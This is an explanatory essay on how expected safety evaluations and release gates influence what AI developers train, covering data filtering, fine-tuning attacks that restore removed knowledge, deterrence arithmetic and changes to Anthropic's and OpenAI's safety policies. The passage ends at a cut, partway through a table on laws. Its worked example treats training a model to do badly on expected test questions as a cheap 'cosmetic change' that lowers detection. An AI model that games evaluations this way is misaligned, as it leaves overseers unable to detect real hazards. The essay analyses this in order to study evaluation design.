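# How expected safety evaluations affect what AI developers choose to train

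## What a developer decides before training, and what comes later

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or whether the protections around the model hold. Developers usually run the decisive tests late, on a finished or nearly finished model, but some of the people who designed the current evaluation system expected much of the benefit to come earlier. A company that knows a test is coming, and believes that a bad result will delay its product, has a reason to change its plans before training. It may leave hazardous material out of the training data, give up a capability, or build protections ahead of time. If that is right, an evaluation may have most of its effect on developers who pass it because they prepared for it. Such a change in conduct is called an anticipatory, or ex ante, effect.

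### Gates and thresholds

An expected safety evaluation affects what a developer chooses to train only if the result has consequences. A gate is a rule or policy under which an evaluation result can block, delay or restrict a model's training or release. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives a simple example. If a model can walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure consumers cannot easily get that help from it, and must delay the model if the protections are not ready.

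The "if" half of such a rule is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures around a trained model that limit misuse or theft: training it to refuse certain requests, classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, limits on access, and security for its weights (the numerical parameters that make it up).

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published set of rules linking thresholds to safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that helped originate these policies, counted twelve companies that had one. Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development. California has built on this practice with Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to write, publish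 and comply with a framework of this kind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives a full example of a gate. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic could still release a model past that threshold, but the model needed the safeguards that Anthropic calls ASL-3, which protect against misuse and against theft of the weights by attackers other than states. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it had to treat the model as above it. Anthropic has since rewritten these rules, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

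### From the choice of data to release

A large language model learns from text, and the developer first decides what that text will contain. Data filtering removes selected material so that the model does not learn it. Nothing is fixed at this stage, and changes take little computation. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) screened a training set for text close to the knowledge behind biological weapons, using a list of keywords and then a small classifier for the documents that the list caught. The screening took less than 1% of the computation used for training. That figure does not account for any useful biology that a filter also removes.

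Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next and ties up a lot of hardware for months. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The cost of the most expensive training run has since grown roughly tenfold, to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. A developer can stop a run or change the mix of data partway, but the model keeps what it has already learned, and removing that cleanly means starting again.

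However, repeating a training run costs less than the whole project did. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, and a developer that repeats a run keeps most of what it learned from that work. For a company with close competitors, a delay of months may well do more harm than the added expense.

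After pretraining, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions, to refuse some of them, and to perform better at particular kinds of task. These later stages are often called post-training. Changing them usually costs much less than a new pretraining run. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's account of that year's international scientific report on AI, describes recent improvements as coming increasingly from post-training. A careful choice of pretraining data therefore does not alone determine what the finished model will be able to do.

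Most policies then call for tests during training, before deployment and after it. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. After a bad result, a developer can still add safeguards, restrict access, postpone the release or shelve the model. The main drawback of testing is the time it takes, which is considerable for thorough tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

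A developer's options after release depend on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers can tighten its classifiers or cut off a customer. If the developer publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone can run and alter it without the developer's safeguards, and no one can recall the copies.

Developers repeat this sequence, which blurs the line between before and after training. O'Brien and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's warning, in the documentation for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, that revisions over the following months could reach the company's critical level for helping novices do harm. A test result like this is about an existing model, but the company gets it while it can still plan the next one.

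### Why it is easier not to teach than to remove

Decisions about training data matter much more because existing methods do not delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model. A company therefore cannot train on everything and then cut out whatever an evaluation finds. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities. It tends to add a thin "wrapper" that makes an ability appear to be gone, and a little more training on a relevant task brings the ability back. If the model never saw the material in training, an attacker has to teach it.

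O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. In earlier work, attackers had undone post-training protections within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often far fewer. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

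The newest evidence points the same way on timing but is less reassuring about filtering itself. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and trained models of up to about one billion parameters. They measured how much medical text an attacker needs before a model predicts such text as well as a model trained without any filter:

| Treatment of the largest model | Medical text needed to undo it |
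|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then a standard unlearning method after pretraining | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering, with active suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million tokens |

Unlearning after training added little protection. Suppression during pretraining, in which the researchers periodically pushed the model away from medical documents as it learned, raised the amount of training text an attacker needed about twentyfold. The two methods differ in more than timing, so the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of acting early. Even two million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text the model had trained on, and filtering alone failed after far fewer. These results measure how well the model predicted medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions about biological threats, which may explain part of the difference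 between the findings. Still, keeping material out of a model's training doesn't guarantee that the model can't learn it later.

All of these attacks require access to the weights. A company that guards its weights well can get much of its protection from safeguards added late. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers combining protections in training, deployment and monitoring so that a single failure does less damage. An open-weight developer's lasting decisions are mostly those it makes before and during pretraining.

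### Deterring a choice and catching a model

An evaluation can reduce danger by catching a bad model after the developer has built it and blocking its release. This works even if the developer gave the test no thought beforehand, but it depends on the test being accurate and on the developer keeping the model secure afterwards. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations argues that a model that fails its test still exists inside the company, where someone may steal it or release it by accident. Janků proposes requiring safety guarantees before development begins.

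Deterrence avoids that problem because the dangerous model is never built. A gate that comes after training can still deter, as long as the developer anticipates it. Some gates do come before training. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, a developer writes a safety case before scaling up a leading model, arguing that the next round of training will not take the model past a hazardous threshold without the necessary protections.

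It is much harder to observe that a safety evaluation deterred a developer from training a dangerous model than that it caught one. When an evaluation catches a dangerous model, there is a failed test and a delayed launch. Good results could mean that the developer changed its plans because it expected the evaluation, that its model was never going to be dangerous, or that the test was too easy. Evidence of deterrence therefore has to come from something other than the scores, such as a record of what the developer changed, when, and why.

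### Three responses and two doubts

A developer that filters training data withholds particular knowledge to keep a model below a threshold, but still wants the model to be as capable as possible at everything else. Forgoing a capability is a larger sacrifice, because the developer drops the training or the product that would have produced it. METR's template could prompt this, because it lets a company stay with a lighter set of tests only if, among other conditions, the company has not specially trained its models on chemical or biological data. A company that valued the lighter tests would have a reason not to build a model specialised in biology.

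Both responses lose significant benefits when knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. METR observed in 2023 that capabilities relevant to bioweapons seem likely to arrive together with very beneficial ones, such as those useful for medical research.

A developer can also keep the capability and build safeguards early, forecasting when a model will cross the threshold and trying to have the protections working by then. In the kind of roadmap Karnofsky describes, a company that expects the dangerous capability in a given number of years has to staff its teams now so that its security is strong enough and its restrictions can withstand "jailbreaks" (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Whether any of the three options is worthwhile depends on what the developer must spend or give up and on how likely it thinks it is that the gate will be enforced.

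Some sceptics think that expected safety evaluations have a negligible effect on what developers choose to train. A developer may have planned the same precautions anyway, for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity, or it may expect to be able to proceed whatever the evaluation shows. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic to work on its policy, gives some support to this view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the requirements beyond ASL-3 were so daunting and abstract that the earlier urgency was gone, and that one realistic option was to make incremental improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon.

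The other doubt is that the developer's response is cosmetic, improving a test result or the company's image without reducing the danger to match. A critic replying to Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) objected that such policies create a perception of safety instead of actual safety. Karnofsky worries about a milder form of this, in which staff who find a requirement unreasonable work hard to satisfy its exact wording but neglect its purpose.

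A decision that a developer would not have made without an expected safety evaluation would be evidence against the view that the effect is negligible. Showing that the changes are more than cosmetic would require signs that the danger itself fell, for instance that a model stays unhelpful to a determined attacker and not only on the published test.

### The 2023 case for responsible scaling policies

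The claim took its present form in the autumn of 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been consulting with several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued that such a policy would not replace real protection, because a developer that adopts one has to get the protections working before it can move on to models that would be too dangerous without them. Anthropic published the first such policy that September. It acknowledged that the policy could require it to pause training, and argued that this gave it a direct incentive to solve the safety problems that stood in the way. Christiano, who had contributed much of the underlying thinking, expected the policies to reduce risk by making key protections more urgent, and by making a pause more likely if those protections came too slowly.

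In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2023) advised other developers to turn the policy's demands into product and research requirements, and to make clear to staff that missing a safety deadline would affect the company's ability to train models and ship products on time. Amodei added that Anthropic's security, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and other teams had already had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time.

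In 2026, Karnofsky said the first goal of the policies had been to create "forcing functions", pressures that make a company act urgently on risk. The commitments did not have to be ironclad, as long as a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly tied to safety. Anthropic expected its own policy to work in a similar way, and now judges that it did lead the company to build stronger safeguards.

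These early arguments were almost entirely about safeguards. METR's 2023 list of protective measures included information security, refusal of harmful requests and alignment research, but did not mention training data. Amodei assumed that an ASL-3 model would be inherently capable of giving dangerous help, and asked that the deployed version never do so. In 2024, Karnofsky briefly mentioned the option of deliberately making models incapable of helping with certain requests, but said it had challenges of its own. The idea that an expected evaluation might also change what a developer chooses to teach a model goes beyond these original arguments, and evidence that companies hired security staff early does not establish it.

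## When an expected gate changes the developer's choice

A company that expects a gate may change what it trains, depending on how much failing would harm it, how likely failure is, and how much it would lose by changing. Economists have a standard way to combine these factors, which comes from the study of crime.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to get more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. Offenders need no unusual motives on this account, only different costs and benefits. If Y is what an offender gains, f is the punishment in money terms and p is the probability of conviction, the expected utility of the offence is

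p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U is how much the offender values a given amount of money. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, this comes down to Y − pf. The threat is then the punishment multiplied by its probability.

Failing a safety evaluation is not a crime, and the usual consequence is a delay, but the same calculation applies to a company deciding what to train. The gate costs the company something only if someone tests the model, the test detects the hazard, and the failed result then has its stated consequence. So the single probability p becomes a product of three:

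**Expected loss = P(tested) × P(detects) × q × L**

P(detects) is the chance that the test finds the hazard, if someone runs it. Credibility, q, is the developer's estimate of the probability that a failed evaluation will have its stated consequence. L is the loss from the delay and from repairing the model late. A response before training is worthwhile when it averts a larger loss than it causes, counting the value of any useful capability the developer gives up. If several responses are worthwhile, the developer should choose the one with the lowest total loss.

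Because the terms are multiplied, the product is small if any one of them is close to zero. For example, a test that catches nearly every dangerous model won't deter developers who expect to release the models it catches anyway.

Becker showed that probability and severity carry equal weight only for someone who is neutral about risk. A 72% chance of losing 30 and a 10% chance of losing 216 have the same expected loss, 21.6, but the rare, large loss would deter a cautious company more, and the likely, smaller one would deter a company that likes risk more. Experienced judges in Becker's time said that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which by this reasoning implies that offenders like risk. It isn't obvious which attitude to risk an AI developer has. The example below assumes a neutral one.

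### A worked example

Suppose a developer is planning a model that would cross a capability threshold for biological weapons if trained on all available data. In this illustration, the developer puts the chance of a test at 0.9, the chance that the test detects the hazard at 0.8, and the loss from failing at 30, in arbitrary units. If it does nothing, its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.8 × 30 × q, or 21.6q.

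The developer has three alternatives. It can filter its training data at a loss of 8, mostly in useful capability, and cut its chance of failing to a quarter. It can make a cosmetic change at a loss of 2, such as training the model to do badly on the kinds of question the developer expects. This lowers the chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.6 but leaves the model just as dangerous. Or it can build safeguards early at a loss of 6. The test will still find the capability, but the protections will be ready, so the loss from failing drops from 30 to 5.

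| Response | Total expected cost | If q = 0.2 | If q = 0.45 | If q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 21.6q | 4.3 | 9.7 | 15.1 |
| Cosmetic change | 2 + 16.2q | 5.2 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| Filter the data | 8 + 5.4q | 9.1 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Build safeguards early | 6 + 3.6q | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.5 |

The first case is a developer that will publish its weights. It can't use the option in the last row of the table, because a sensible evaluator gives no credit for safeguards that users can remove. Doing nothing is cheapest until q reaches about 0.37, where 21.6q equals 2 + 16.2q. The cosmetic change is then cheapest until q reaches about 0.56, where 2 + 16.2q equals 8 + 5.4q. The developer filters only when q is higher than that.

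A closed developer, which keeps the weights on its own servers, does nothing until q reaches about 0.33. Above that point, doing nothing costs more (21.6q) than building safeguards early (6 + 3.6q), so it builds them. It never filters, because in this example safeguards cost less than filtering and reduce the loss more. Neither developer gains by combining filtering with early safeguards. For a closed developer facing a fully credible gate, the combination would cost 14.9, against 9.6 for safeguards alone.

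Both sceptical views about expected evaluations are therefore right at some levels of credibility. The gate has no effect on a developer that doubts it, and at a middling level of credibility the open-weight developer makes only cosmetic changes. Making a weak gate somewhat more credible could therefore improve test scores without reducing danger. The closed developer's behaviour also means that a lack of filtering is poor evidence that a gate has failed, since the company may have responded in another way.

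### What moves the thresholds

These results depend more on some of the assumed numbers than on others. The next table changes one assumption at a time. When L changes, the cost of failing with safeguards ready stays at one sixth of L.

| Assumption | Open-weight developer | Closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Nothing up to q = 0.37, cosmetic up to 0.56, then filters | Nothing up to 0.33, then safeguards |
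| L is 15 | Nothing up to 0.74, then cosmetic | Nothing up to 0.67, then safeguards |
| L is 60 | Nothing up to 0.19, cosmetic up to 0.28, then filters | Nothing up to 0.17, then safeguards |
| Cosmetic change lowers detection only to 0.7 | Nothing up to 0.49, then filters | Nothing up to 0.33, then safeguards |
| Cosmetic change lowers detection to 0.3 | Nothing up to 0.15, then cosmetic | Nothing up to 0.15, cosmetic up to 0.89, then safeguards |
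| Filtering costs 4 | Nothing up to 0.25, then filters | Nothing up to 0.25, then filters |
| Filtering costs 14 | Nothing up to 0.37, then cosmetic | Nothing up to 0.33, then safeguards |

Doubling L has the same effect as doubling q, so a larger loss from delay can offset a lower chance that the gate will hold. With an L of 15, however, the open-weight developer would not filter even if it were certain that the gate would hold.

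L is probably larger when a rival is close behind, because the rival sells its product during the delay. But competition may also raise the cost of precautions, since a filtered model could lose customers to an unfiltered one. If competition doubled every cost in the example, the thresholds would not change. Competition strengthens the gate only if it raises the cost of delay by a larger proportion than the cost of precautions.

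Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled a race of this kind in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. Developers that skip precautions save money and move faster, but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and the prize is large, developers as a group do better by taking precautions once the risk of disaster passes about 33%. But competition drives them to skip precautions until the risk reaches about 78%. Penalties that slow careless developers can help when the risk is between those two figures, but below 33% they hold back development that would have been better done fast. In several cases, Han and colleagues found that rewards for careful developers encouraged safety without that drawback. In the worked example, a reward such as a quicker review for a filtered model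 would directly reduce the disadvantage of filtering.

If the test becomes worse at detecting the hazard in every model, the effect is the same as lowering L, but a test that is easy to game does more damage. When a cosmetic change lowers detection to 0.3, the open-weight developer never filters, and even the closed developer prefers the cosmetic change over most of the range. If detection stays at 0.65 or higher after the change, neither developer chooses it. An evaluator could therefore get more filtering by making the test harder to game, without making its threat more credible.

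Evaluators' time is also limited, which affects P(tested). Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose borrowing from the models that US agencies have used to schedule air marshals and coast guard patrols. In these models, the defender commits to a pattern of inspection, the attacker observes it and then chooses a target, and the defender does best by inspecting partly at random. Suppose an evaluator can examine only one of biology and cyberattack skills. If it always examines biology, P(tested) for cyberattack skills is zero. If it chooses by tossing a coin, P(tested) is 0.5 for each. But at 0.5, the open-weight developer in the worked example does nothing until q reaches 0.67, and has no reason to prefer filtering to a cosmetic change unless q is 1.

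The last two rows of the table vary the cost of filtering. At a cost of 4, filtering is the best choice for both developers and the cosmetic stage disappears. Above 12.8, the open-weight developer never filters, however credible the gate. At a cost of 5, the closed developer filters when q is between about 0.31 and 0.56. Above that range it switches to safeguards, which cut the cost of failing by more, so a more credible gate would mean less filtering. Screening itself is cheap, so the cost of filtering depends mainly on what useful knowledge the filter removes and what that knowledge is worth to the company.

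The benefit of filtering is uncertain too. If it only halved the chance of failing, its total cost would be 8 + 10.8q, and the open-weight developer would stay with the cosmetic change even at full credibility. The benefit could easily be this small if evaluators fine-tune the model before testing it, as an attacker would, and a little training restores the filtered knowledge.

### What customers and reputation do without a gate

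The worked example assumes that filtering benefits a developer only by improving its chance of passing. In practice, customers may pay more for a safer model, and a company may worry about its reputation. If these benefits were worth 3 units to the open-weight developer, the net cost of filtering would be 5, and the developer would switch directly from doing nothing to filtering at a q of about 0.31. If they were worth more than 8, the developer would filter even without a gate, so the gate would not be the cause.

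Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, calculates how much safety market incentives would produce. In the paper's setup, one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency suffers reputational damage or penalties. The provider doesn't bear these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then the businesses negotiate their fees, add safety training of their own and compete for customers.

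In Tsoy's model accidents become rarer as the amount of safety data grows, but each further example helps less than the last. A business that trains the model itself aims for a total amount of safety data equal to

(β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b is the added cost of an undertrained model, A is how strongly profits depend on costs, λ is the price of an example, and β is how quickly accidents fall with more data. If β is 1, doubling the cost of accidents raises the amount of safety data by about 41%. Fines for accidents work by raising b, and subsidies by lowering λ.

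The provider tends to do too little safety work. This work benefits every customer, but the provider bargains with them one at a time and gets only part of the value back. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and has equal bargaining power with its customers, who also do some of their own training. If its contribution to their safety grows with the square root of the data it collects, the provider will collect about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The businesses would gain by jointly paying for more, but bargaining separately doesn't lead them to do so.

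Tsoy's analysis of audits shows how a gate can leave a product no safer. Suppose each business wants a total safety level of 100. The provider contributes 50, so the business adds the other 50. If an auditor then requires the provider to contribute 80, the business cuts its own share to 20, and the finished product is exactly as safe as before. The audit raises safety only if it requires more than 100 from the provider. Likewise, a standard for the finished product has no effect until it exceeds the level of safety the market already delivers. Very strict rules raise safety but reduce profits, and they may drive the provider out of the market or slow AI adoption.

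The results don't extend to the hazards behind most capability thresholds. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and assumes that safety training never makes a model less useful and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, so q is effectively 1. A more fundamental limit is that the provider is rewarded only for sparing its customers the cost of accidents. A biological attack would mostly harm people with no connection to the companies that bought the model, so those companies have little reason to pay extra to prevent one. Market pressure should therefore reduce toxic language or bad advice much more than it reduces weapons risks, so a gate can add more protection against weapons.

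### Projects that nobody proposes

A developer can also drop the project. Suppose an open-weight model like the one in the worked example would earn its developer a profit of 10 before any costs from the gate. Once q passes about 0.49, every available response costs more than 10, so the developer abandons the model before q reaches the level at which it would have filtered. A closed developer with the same expected profit could still go ahead, because early safeguards cost it at most 9.6.

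Economists have studied this choice mostly with drug approval in mind. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research on a product that may be good or bad. The results are public, and the regulator approves the product once the evidence makes it likely enough to be good. The company profits from approval whether or not the product is good, so it continues the research until it wins approval or approval looks too unlikely to justify the cost.

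If research were free and instant, the evidence for a product with a 40% starting chance of being good would reach an 80% standard half the time and a 95% standard about 42% of the time. With real costs, the company also has to pay for more research to meet the higher standard. Henry and Ottaviani proved that a higher standard makes the company give up sooner when the early evidence is bad. If the product's starting chance of being good is low enough, the company does no research at all, whatever standard the regulator promises.

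They also found that the regulator does better by committing in advance to a more lenient standard than it would otherwise apply. Without this commitment, the regulator will keep asking for more research because the company pays for it, and a company that foresees this gives up early. With an AI gate, developers likewise need to believe in the consequences of passing as well as those of failing, because a developer that expects new demands after every good result has less reason to spend money on getting one. The q in the formula covers only failure.

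When research is costly, companies in this model abandon some projects that society would want them to pursue. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) raise a related concern that liability can discourage activities with large benefits to other people. They conclude that regulators who use approval rules should make them lenient. An AI developer that drops a biology model because of a gate may likewise be dropping one that would benefit society.

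*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The company can run up to two public experiments, and after each result it can submit the product, continue or withdraw. The regulator has a higher standard than the company and sometimes rejects applications to discourage companies with weaker products from applying. This deters companies with the worst products, but the regulator can't reliably distinguish products just below its standard from those just above. The average quality of the products it approves is often exactly the minimum it will accept. If AI developers behave the same way, a gate would deter submissions of plainly dangerous models but attract many models close to the threshold, where a small error in the test matters most.

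Carpenter and Ting compared their theory with records from the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 16,723 drugs with reliable records of clinical development, companies had submitted only 2,789, or about 17%, so most of the selection happened before the regulator made a decision. But the count includes drugs still in development and drugs that didn't work, so it doesn't reveal how many drugs companies dropped because they expected rejection. The statistical tests covered approved drugs only. Among large companies whose drugs had long trials, the theory predicts that bad approvals become less common as company size grows, and the data consistently supported this. For short trials, the theory predicts the opposite. Support for that prediction was mixed, and in one case came from a sample of just 18 drugs.

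In both of these models, research reveals how good a product is but cannot improve it. They can explain why a developer might forgo a capability, but they don't predict whether it would redesign its AI system by filtering the training data. Anticipation is attractive for AI because of that redesign.

### A reason not to look

A company can also influence P(detects) by how hard it looks for hazards itself. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) study a company that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and investigating early whether it does harm. In a simple version, moving a tenth of the budget to the investigation lowers the chance of a successful product by a tenth and gives a one in ten chance of finding out how harmful the product is. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market, when it can investigate, fine the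 company if there is proof of harm, or ban the product.

They show that rules which lead the regulator to make the best decisions after launch give the company no reason to investigate before launch. If the likely harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so a company that finds proof of harm is only fined for it. If the likely harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown. Proof could then save the product from a ban, but the fine takes all the profit. To get companies to investigate before launch, the rules have to differ from those that work best afterward, for instance by allowing bans without proof when the likely harm is small, or by limiting fines when it is large.

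The rule in Anthropic's 2025 policy that put the burden of proof on the company was a provision of the first kind, because the company could not avoid the gate by failing to find out whether a hazard existed. A gate that applies only to proven hazards would give a developer a reason to run fewer tests.

Competition makes each company investigate less, because money spent looking for harm weakens its position in the race. Total investigation can still rise because several companies are looking, particularly if luck plays a large part in who wins. Figueroa and colleagues had in mind products that a company can't easily modify once it discovers the harm, such as asbestos or leaded paint. An AI developer that finds a hazard early can often do something about it, which should make early investigation more worthwhile than in their model.

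### The inputs nobody has measured

When Becker wrote, researchers had already used differences between US states to estimate how rates of seven serious crimes responded to the probability and severity of punishment. No similar estimates exist for safety evaluations, because few companies have adopted gates and no one can observe the same developer with and without one.

P(tested) is the easiest input to judge, because a published policy usually specifies which models a company will test and when. Nobody has measured P(detects) for a developer that is trying to pass. Measuring it would require a set of models whose real danger is already known, including some altered to do well on the test. Kim and colleagues say that realistically estimating the harm from different failures remains an open problem for their approach. They add that human reviewers, weaker AI models and automated tests make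 different kinds of error, and that no common framework yet describes them.

L is a commercial figure that depends on a company's rivals and on how long the repair would take, and developers don't publish it. Researchers have measured how much computation filtering takes and how much it lowers test scores, but not what the lost capability would have been worth to customers. The size of the cosmetic discount, from 0.8 to 0.6 in the example, is also a guess, and it largely determines whether the open-weight developer ever filters. The hardest input to observe is q, because it is a belief held inside the company, and a developer has little reason to announce that it doubts its own policy.

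## Why the threat behind a gate may be weak or backfire

Whether a developer finds a gate's threat credible depends on how it expects the enforcer to respond to a bad result. By then the developer has already trained the model and spent the money, and the enforcer may prefer not to act. Game theorists analyse such situations by backward induction, working out the last decision first and then what people who foresee it will do earlier.

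### Reasoning back from a failed test

Take a company that has published its own gate. It trains a model, tests it, and the model fails. The company can now delay the release, at a loss of L, or release the model anyway. Releasing it exposes the company to h, its own share of the expected damage, and to b, the cost of having broken its word. If it cares only about these costs, it will keep to its policy only if

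**h + b > L**

The cost of training doesn't appear, because the company has spent that money either way. Outsiders would bear most of the damage from a biological attack, so h may be far smaller than the danger to society.

Managers can make the same comparison before training. If they expect L to be larger, they expect to release the model whatever the test shows, so the gate gives them no reason to leave anything out of the training data. This is the commitment problem, in which the company may want others to believe its promise but will not want to keep it when the time comes.

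A larger loss from delay therefore makes the threat more frightening but also makes the company less likely to carry it out. Suppose the company thinks any value of h + b between 0 and 40 is equally likely. If L is 10, the company has a 75% chance of enforcing its rule, so the expected loss is 7.5. If L is 20, the chance falls to 50% and the expected loss rises to 10. The expected loss falls back to 7.5 when L is 30 and to zero when L is 40.

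A government agency doesn't lose sales when it blocks a model, so its threat should be more credible than a developer's. But blocking a model deprives the public of a useful product and may cause a domestic company to fall behind foreign ones. The agency also needs the legal power to act.

### What Anthropic dropped and kept

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a well-documented case of a self-imposed gate. The company used to describe it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections would keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund interpreted this as implying a pause if the protections were not ready. Anthropic removed that description in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

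Even the first version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version's much broader exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were conditional all along, and that the rewrite changed the starting point for future models. Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now starts from more modest ones, and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

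Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 safeguards at its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and no existing protection became weaker. The change is easier to see at the next threshold, for models that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) recommends that the whole industry meet roughly RAND's Security Level 4 at that threshold, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves. But Anthropic's plan for itself is protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use.

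Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. It replaced the old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and a Risk Report, published every three to six months, in which it explains whether it thinks its models' benefits justify their risks.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its thresholds proved ambiguous, so it could take precautions itself but could not make a strong case that others should. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might be unable to meet some of the later requirements, and RAND describes its own highest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

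Anthropic reasoned much as backward induction predicts. It looked ahead to a threshold where its rule would be very costly, decided that following the rule when other developers did not would be a mistake, and changed it before reaching the threshold. Its stated motive is public safety as well as commercial survival, but the effect on the rule's credibility is similar to that of a purely commercial motive.

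Williams and Freund were critical at first. They think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to high risk in a Risk Report will not attract the scrutiny that breaking a promise to pause would have. They worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding the new transparency measures. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

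Williams and Freund came to see the update more favourably because the alternatives looked worse. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the exit. They prefer a company that is honest about its constraints. They had already thought an actual pause unlikely, so the old threat already had little credibility with observers like them. Others had taken the threat as binding, and some of them have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments.

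### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

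Critics objected to the clause at the time (Fortune, 2025). The clause lets the least careful company at the frontier loosen OpenAI's gate as well as its own. The conditions limit how much OpenAI can loosen its gate, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

The clause still appears to be in force. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since at least August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applies the existing thresholds and links to the April 2025 announcement.

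### What the law adds

A law can ease the commitment problem by giving the final decision to someone who has no sales to lose. The European Union's AI Act goes furthest, and developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to the largest developers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute are government bodies that test models by agreement with the companies.

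| Rule or body | What a developer must do after a bad result | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from its most capable models | Require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model; fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | If it has signed, hold back or restrict the model until it judges the risk acceptable | Use the AI Act's powers; the code has no separate fines |
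| California's SB 53 | Follow its own published framework | Seek up to $1 million per violation in court |
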